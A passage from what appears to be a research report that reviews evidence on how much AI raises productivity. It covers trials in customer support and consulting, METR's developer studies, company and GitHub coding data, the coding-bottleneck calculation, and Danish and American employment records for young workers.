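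Across all 13 models, AI raised earnings per minute by 81 percent, the starting point for the 175 percent in Merali's forecast. But the average time per task fell by only about 100 seconds out of 1,600, or 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Someone who finishes a task in five minutes earns $3 a minute, while someone who takes half an hour earns 50 cents, so a few more very fast finishers can raise average earnings per minute a lot while total working time hardly changes. For an employer who pays by the hour, the 6 percent is closer to the relevant number, and it is well below the 27 percent that Acemoglu assumed.

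Merali also had graders mark the quality of what the models produced on their own for self-contained tasks, such as interpreting data or writing an analysis. The models' average grade rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6. People working without AI averaged 3.5, while people working with AI averaged about 4.35, whether their model was weak or strong.

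So people improved the output of the weaker models and made the output of the strongest ones worse. Merali suggests that users settle for work that seems good enough. This is a bit puzzling, because most people with the strongest models would probably have earned more in bonuses by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps they couldn't tell that it was better than their own version.

Merali's participants had only a chat window. They gained much less on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The yearly improvement on those tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. An agent that can operate the spreadsheet itself might do much better, so this result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026.

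Field evidence on those tools will take time to appear. The GPT-3 rollout in customer support began in 2020, the first draft of the study appeared in 2023, and a journal published it in 2025. The Alibaba paper is dated November 2026 but describes a tool from 2023.

Two experiments published in 2026 add evidence on who benefits from AI, though both took place outside ordinary jobs. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Gálvez and Lombardi, 2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an assistant. Participants did better with AI, and the less educated gained most, but education still made a difference when participants later worked without AI.

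In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and others with conventional materials. Their skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted how much it helped them, while their university grades and prior knowledge did not. If this holds more widely, AI narrows the gaps between workers that come from education and prior knowledge, but creates a new gap based on how well they use it.

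### From a task to a firm

Bengio and colleagues report productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. These ranges need careful reading because studies measure productivity differently. For example, Noy and Zhang's 40 percent saving in time means 67 percent more output per hour, while resolving 15 percent more support issues per hour means a 13 percent saving in time. Alibaba's result is far below both ranges. Even so, it is reasonable to expect smaller gains in workplaces than in controlled studies, and still smaller gains across a whole firm.

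Researchers choose tasks that a participant can finish in one sitting and a grader can mark. Real jobs also include meetings, waiting for other people and deciding what needs doing, so AI saves a smaller share of time over a whole week than it does on the trial tasks.

Checking the AI's output reduces the time saved further. If the writers in Noy and Zhang's trial had needed five minutes to verify the facts in ChatGPT's draft, their saving would have dropped from 11 minutes to 6, or from 40 percent to 22. The brand task shows that not checking can lead to mistakes, which measures of time don't capture.

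People also leave the tools unused for much of their work. At Alibaba, staff used suggestions in about 29 percent of chats on an average working day, and full use would have shortened chats by 4.1 percent. Multiplying the two gives 1.2 percent, almost exactly the effect the trial found. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that workers across many sectors had adopted AI, but usually for a narrow range of tasks. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that most knowledge workers now have the tools and that the difficulty is fitting them into how people work.

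Faster support doesn't increase the number of software problems customers have, so the company benefits little from the saved time until it employs fewer people, shortens customers' waits or moves staff to other work. Even then, the gain for the whole company is limited by the share of its spending that goes on support.

Some of the adjustments are upwards. In the GPT-3 study, newer staff were less likely to quit once they had the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that replacing a US support worker costs $10,000 to $20,000, and issues resolved per hour don't measure the saving from lower turnover. Firms may also get more out of AI once they reorganise work around it, which a four-week trial can't show.

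### Trials and AGI

For forecasting the next few years of AI assistants, these trials are the best available evidence of how much labour AI saves per task. They are much less useful for forecasting AGI, because they compare people who have AI with people who don't, whereas the economic case for AGI depends on how AI working alone compares with a person.

The difference would grow as models improved. If the GPT-3 study were repeated with a model that could solve every customer's problem, support staff would still have to read each suggestion and click to send it, so the measured gain would level off at the speed they could do this. The trial would measure only how useful the model was as an assistant, even though the company could have given it the whole job.

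Merali's grades suggest that something like this has already happened on short written tasks. Better models produced better work on their own, but a forecaster who saw only the assisted work would conclude that better models had stopped improving quality.

High grades on Merali's 26-minute tasks are weak evidence that the models could replace the consultants. The tasks came with written instructions and all the necessary material, whereas in a real project somebody has to find out what the client needs and notice when the question is wrong. A consultant's job also consists of hundreds of connected assignments.

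Trials can also miss automation that has already happened. At Alibaba, every customer talks to a chatbot first, and human staff see only the cases it fails to resolve. Ni and colleagues measured how much an assistant helps staff with those cases. If the chatbot improved enough to resolve half of them, Alibaba would need far fewer support workers, but a new trial with the remaining staff could still show that the assistant shortened their chats by 1 percent.

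## Studies of AI in software development

Programmers took up language models early and use them heavily. By 2026 more than 70 percent of developers said they used AI every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Programmers' work also leaves unusually good records. Version control systems record who changed which line and when, so researchers can follow the output of thousands of people week by week. If language models have already made any occupation much more productive, the gains should appear first in software development.

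### The first Copilot trials

The trial that Acemoglu left out of his average tested GitHub Copilot. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot needed about 56 percent less time than those without it. But the task was small and self-contained, the programmers could see the tests their server had to pass, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on code for many similar servers.

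Cui and co-authors later tested Copilot in three field experiments and found a productivity gain of roughly 26 percent. Comparing this figure directly with the earlier 56 percent reduction in time understates the gap, because taking 56 percent less time means producing more than twice as much per hour.

By early 2025 some developers were reporting that AI made them five or ten times as productive, and sceptics on AI forums asked where the extra software was. The big gains may have been real but rare. If ten people in a company of 1,000 worked ten times as fast, the company's output would rise by only 9 percent, which outsiders would hardly notice. Developers might also have been describing their speed on the few tasks that suit AI best, or they might have been wrong about how fast they were working.

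### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study run between February and June 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

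The developers listed real work their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, AI couldn't inflate the results by leading them to split up their work or write longer code.

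When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own working times, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but a large speed-up in this setting is very unlikely.

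The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had finished in 48 minutes when they had taken 71. Outside experts were even further off, with the 34 economists METR asked predicting savings of 39 percent and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38 percent.

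The developers got the direction of AI's effect wrong, but they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, or doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge of a project that a contributor of five years has.

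People kept using a tool that slowed them down even though they were free to ignore it. The simplest explanation is that they thought it was helping. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make an hour feel shorter, though Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this unclear.

Critics objected that only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, so the trial may have measured people learning a new tool. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those with earlier Cursor experience and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the trial had only 16 developers.

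Developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code, relative to the forecast length of the task, when they could use AI. Measuring productivity in lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain in the same experiment, which matters for every study that counts output.

The trial is good evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own speed. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on programming in general, because experts on big, mature projects have the least to gain from an assistant that lacks their knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues say that AI might substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

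### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that the experiment had a serious problem because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

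For the ten returning developers, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, it estimates a 4 percent reduction, with an interval from 15 percent less time to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

The true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part. Among those who did, between 30 and 50 percent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

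A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 5 percent, and one 20-hour task, which AI shortens to two hours. AI roughly halves the total time, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer submits only the nine ordinary tasks, the experiment finds a saving of 5 percent. METR thinks that a minority of developers and tasks dropped out in this way, so the actual bias may be much smaller.

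In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for such variation in the tasks that developers submitted. The reanalysis found an overall saving of 6 percent, rising to 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot and 25 percent for the developer with the largest estimated gain. Developers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, but nothing in the submitted data comes close to a fivefold speed-up.

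METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. This kind of trial works less well as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

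METR has since tried other methods. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, about a quarter of them software engineers. METR (2026) asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. These can differ because AI can quickly produce things that weren't worth making before, like an elaborate dashboard for a small data set. The median answer was three times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

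These answers may well be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined the seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and concluded that the two whose public work it could inspect had both overstated their gains. Looking back, respondents also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and used different measures, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the mismatch is some reason to doubt the survey answers.

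A more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares the two models on one task, but without a no-AI group it can't show how much either adds to a person working alone. The result suggests that the tools were still improving quickly in 2026.

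### A company that set out to double its output

Researchers who use company records don't have to persuade anyone to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the main code.

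He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, from 21.2 to 44.3. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

AI doesn't necessarily explain the whole increase. Developers started using it at different times, so He and colleagues could compare them with co-workers over the same months, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did in customer support. They attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to a developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, mostly in early 2026. AI could have caused that too, for example through automated reviewers that speed up everyone's work, so its full effect is between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because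 developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, although a target like this encourages it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers added proportionally more features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers did not later undo a larger share of changes.

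The stable revert rate rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but not bugs that nobody has noticed yet, and people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with.

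The gain was much larger in code the company had started since 2022 (44 percent after adopting AI) than in older code (12 percent, which could be due to chance). That fits METR's finding that AI helped least on large, mature projects. The heaviest AI users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do.

Monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, a modest cost of about $19 per pull request. Acemoglu's assumption that using AI will be profitable for only 23 percent of the tasks it can do now looks far too low for programming. But this company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and was enthusiastic about the technology, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

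### From code to released software

A company can merge twice as many code changes without releasing twice as much software to its customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, to measure how much of the gain in coding reaches released software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

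The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own computer, edit files while the developer watches. Independent agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request. The table shows the increase about half a year after adoption. A commit is a bundle of changes saved together, and a release is a packaged version for people to use.

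| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |
| Independent agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | not measured |

For autocomplete and supervised agents, the gain shrinks with each step towards finished software. Independent agents partly break this pattern by raising pull requests more than commits, probably because they create pull requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues' headline figures, 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, are the totals of the commits column and the last column. Neither figure describes a single group of developers, because the autocomplete results come from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the agent results from later adopters. The gain in releases also came mainly from Claude Code users, at 29 percent, and was close to zero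 for the other two supervised agents.

People often take up a new tool just when they are about to do a lot of work, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. To see how much, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Even if the timing of adoption caused that entire rise, most of the 109 percent rise for supervised agents would remain.

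They also looked at app stores, which is the closest anyone has come to answering the sceptics of 2025. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. But people didn't use more new software, as total downloads or ratings in the first three months after launch stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

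Perhaps the additional apps aren't very good, or perhaps people have only so much time to find and try new ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and a program that someone builds for their own use can be valuable even if nobody downloads it. The extra code may therefore still be worth something, but the app store data show no boom in software that the public wants.

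Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern across 718 private companies. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at coding, but output didn't rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

The studies disagree about who benefits. In customer support and office writing, weaker workers gained most. Demirer and colleagues likewise found larger percentage gains among less active programmers, while He and colleagues found little difference between junior and senior engineers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in a study of about 160,000 GitHub developers, less experienced programmers used AI most but experienced ones got the productivity gains.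 Experienced programmers can probably spot bad code more easily, but they also need less help, so which group gains more may depend on the project.

They also disagree about whether better models help, which matters more for forecasting. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The gain in commits was steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They conclude that the increase came mainly from the model, not from practice. By contrast, He and colleagues found that output grew as developers used AI more, but they detected no extra gain for AI users after any new model. However, almost everyone at the company they studied was using AI by then, so they had few non-users for comparison. Demirer and colleagues' evidence is stronger on this point, and it counts against forecasts that assume AI won't improve.

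### The bottleneck calculation

Writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Dubach (2026) puts it at 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software. The rest includes finding out what users need, designing the program, testing it, reviewing other people's changes and fixing what breaks. Amdahl's law, the rule behind Verschuere and Cameron's model, gives the effect of speeding up one part:

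$$\text{Output per hour, relative to before} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. For example, a developer might spend 30 percent of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, writing code.

- If AI doubles coding speed, the week's work takes 34 hours, and output per hour rises by 18 percent.
- If coding becomes ten times as fast, the work takes 29.2 hours, and output rises by 37 percent.
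- If coding takes no time at all, the other 28 hours remain, and output rises by 43 percent.

So even a perfect code writer raises a developer's overall productivity by at most 43 percent, and most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in coding speed. With Dubach's range for the share of work that is coding, the limit is between 33 and 54 percent. This is one way a developer can really be ten times as fast at a task while the employer sees very little gain.

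The 43 percent estimate also depends on developers putting the saved hours into the rest of the job. In Demirer and colleagues' model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If human effort stays the same at every later stage, unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only about 9 percent, roughly what autocomplete had already achieved by 2022. Better autocomplete alone would therefore add almost nothing, though Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the model is highly simplified.

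The company that doubled its pull requests exceeded the 43 percent limit, which seems impossible if AI only wrote code. This may be partly because pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, or because coding took up more than 30 percent of the work there. But AI also took over much of the reviewing, which is part of the other 70 percent, so the 28 hours of non-coding work were no longer fixed.

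The limit rises quickly as AI takes on more of the other work. If coding takes no time and AI also halves the remaining 28 hours, the developer's output is 2.9 times what it was. If AI does nine-tenths of the remaining work, output is about 14 times the original. If AI does all of it, output no longer depends on the developer's hours, only on computing power and how much software people want.

The bottleneck argument is sound for a tool that only writes code, however good the tool gets. It doesn't apply to AGI as Korinek and Suh define it, because a system that performs all human tasks can also talk to users, choose what to build and check the result. The 43 percent limit assumes that the system can't do this other work.

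Having AI review all of a company's code removes the bottleneck only if the reviews are good enough that people don't have to repeat them or clean up afterwards. Demirer and colleagues see the bottleneck moving as tools improve, from writing code when developers use autocomplete to reviewing and releasing it when they use agents. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers, for now, to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages. We would need employment records to tell whether firms have acted on such advice by hiring fewer young programmers.

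### Two large rewrites

In some of the most impressive single cases, people had already done much of the other 70 percent. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two to do the same work.

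A trial of two-hour tasks could not have found gains like these. But a rewrite suits AI unusually well, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Nobody has to work out what users want, and developers can run both versions and compare the results. There is also no control group. The estimate of a year or two is one person's judgement of how long the work would have taken without AI, which is what METR's developers got wrong. Even so, that estimate would have to be enormously wrong for 11 days to be an ordinary pace for half a million lines.

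Both cases show that agents can complete very large tasks under light supervision when the goal is clear. They are weaker evidence of how agents would perform on new products, where deciding on the goal is much of the job. Tests in which agents complete whole freelance projects are closer to that kind of work.

### AI companies' own progress

AI companies have the newest models and plenty of programmers who know how to use them, so they are a good place to look for large gains. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

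According to the same report, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which makes this less surprising. If AI writes most of the code but people are still involved in most changes, the bottleneck calculation predicts a limited gain. Research also has its own bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to say the opposite. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to the News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true. AI might have become important only very recently, or it might be keeping progress on its earlier trend as further gains get harder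 to find. But the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on an index that the lab had tracked over time.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

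The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the estimate. The estimate also concerns progress on benchmarks with clear answers, where AI has always done best.

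## Employment records and national productivity statistics

If language models save workers as much time as the trials suggest, workers should be earning more or working fewer hours, employers should need fewer of them, or the country should be producing more. Economists have looked for these effects in tax records, payrolls and surveys of firms. So far they have found almost nothing in pay, and a growing but disputed gap in the employment of young people.

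### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to government records of their earnings, hours and occupations. They later extended the paper and retitled it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Working with Statistics Denmark, they invited 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024 to answer questions about AI chatbots. All worked in one of 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Each round produced about 25,000 usable responses, and the 2024 round covered 7,000 workplaces. The government records included monthly data for every respondent, up to June 2024 in the first version of the paper and December 2024 in the second.

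Denmark is a good place to look for early effects because Danes use AI about as much as Americans do, employers can hire and dismiss people cheaply, and most workers in these occupations negotiate their pay every year.

By late 2024, about 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots. Where employers did nothing, 41 percent of workers had tried one at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had tried one and 28 percent used one daily.

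Users said that chatbots saved them an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, or roughly an hour a week. Trials in customer support, writing and programming found savings several times as large. Humlum and Vestergaard say the difference arose because researchers had run trials in the occupations that gain most, and because many ordinary workers get little support from their employers. The 2.8 percent is also the workers' own estimate, and the programmers in METR's study were badly wrong about how much time they saved.

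Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users without such encouragement, even after adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience. But these users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so a simple comparison of pay would overstate the effect of chatbots. The researchers instead compared how much each group's pay changed after November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes any fixed pay advantage users already had, and assumes that the two groups' pay would have changed by similar amounts without chatbots.

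In this comparison, chatbots made no detectable difference to earnings or recorded hours. The first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent, and the second ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Both estimates were close to zero, so the wider limit doesn't mean that an effect had started to appear. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Estimates for single occupations were also near zero, though much less precise.

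In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that users received only 3 to 7 percent of their productivity gains as higher pay. For someone earning $65,000, a gain of 2.8 percent is worth about $1,800 a year, of which the worker would get between $55 and $127. 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Those who switched saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but they were too few to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work. It could also be that people in a new job have more to ask a chatbot, and that many people who change occupation do so for better pay.

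If AI lowered the pay of every accountant, whether or not they used it, comparing users with non-users would miss the fall. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 percent of national hours and earnings, and that 99.5 percent of non-users said AI hadn't affected their pay. An effect on users and non-users alike therefore seems unlikely, at least up to the end of 2024.

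The study is weaker evidence about productivity because the researchers had firms' accounts only up to 2022 and couldn't check whether workplaces with chatbots produced more. Employers could have gained from the saved time without raising pay or cutting hours.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most widely discussed evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also worked on the customer-support study, analysed ADP's records with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they argued that AI was beginning to have a significant and disproportionate effect on entry-level workers. Their 2026 revision includes data up to June of that year.

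"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" follows firms that used ADP's payroll services continuously from January 2021, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings from the study that Acemoglu relied on, and compares how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed jobs, there were now 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. Nearly half of the 19 percent gap the researchers report comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

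*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) first put the relative fall at 13 percent, then at 16 percent in its November version. Both figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for events at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent, which comes from a newer and simpler measure. By that newer measure, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points in about a year.

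The same records show no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, employment grew by about 10 percent. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs weren't leaving or losing them more often than before.

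Pay has responded little to AI. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Steven Davis's finding that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 while wages there have not fallen. Employers rarely cut salaries quickly, so steady pay doesn't rule out weaker demand for workers.

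The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation mostly hand tasks over to its model Claude (automation) or work through them with its help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was common, but not in those where use was more collaborative. An increase of one standard deviation in the automation measure went with about 10 percent less employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the link weakened steadily with age.

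### Other reasons for the gap

Fortune (2026) reports that critics immediately objected to the first version. Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. They began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms often hire less when borrowing costs more. Remote work might also have made firms reluctant to hire beginners, who are harder to train from a distance. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for other differences between them. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind, using firms with records since 2018.

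| Adjustment | Gap by June 2026 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the jobs they affect most, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. This isn't conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity to rates is based on changes before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 rises affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

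Education matters much more. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Graduates may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is the better estimate. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Among occupations that employ few graduates, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed ones, so trouble in the graduate job market can't be the only cause.

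The pandemic explains some of the earlier changes in employment. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 because people could do much of their work from home. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. By November 2022 it had fallen back to its 2018 and 2019 level, and it then fell another 17 points. If firms had only been correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped near the old level. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes the results very little.

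National surveys cast more doubt on the 19 percent figure because they show a much smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell only 2.2 points behind the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance. ADP's records for the same period show a gap of 13.2 points. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows much faster growth in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for part of the difference. The gap therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

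Danish records give another reason to doubt that AI explains the decline in early-career employment. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark in software development, customer support, law and marketing. Unlike ADP's anonymous data, their records show which workplaces had taken up AI. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use reduced their share of young staff no more than others did. Even if the effect at all of these workplaces was the largest consistent with the data, chatbots would explain 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in the early-career share, less than a quarter.

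The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before agents became common. That timing cannot fully explain the difference between the two countries, because almost two-thirds of the American gap between the most and least exposed fifths had already opened by 2024. If American firms behaved like Danish ones, their own use of chatbots explains little of that early part of the gap.

Firms might have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, even if they weren't using it yet. The Danish comparison wouldn't show this. Some American evidence also supports AI as the cause. The decline in exposed young workers' employment was steepest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states probably differ in many other ways, such as how many technology firms they have. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects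 on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

AI probably explains some of the American gap, especially the part that has opened since 2024. Interest rates and remote work do not easily explain the link with automated uses of AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect, and the education adjustment and the Danish results are good reasons to expect AI's share to be well below 19 percent.

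### France and Canada

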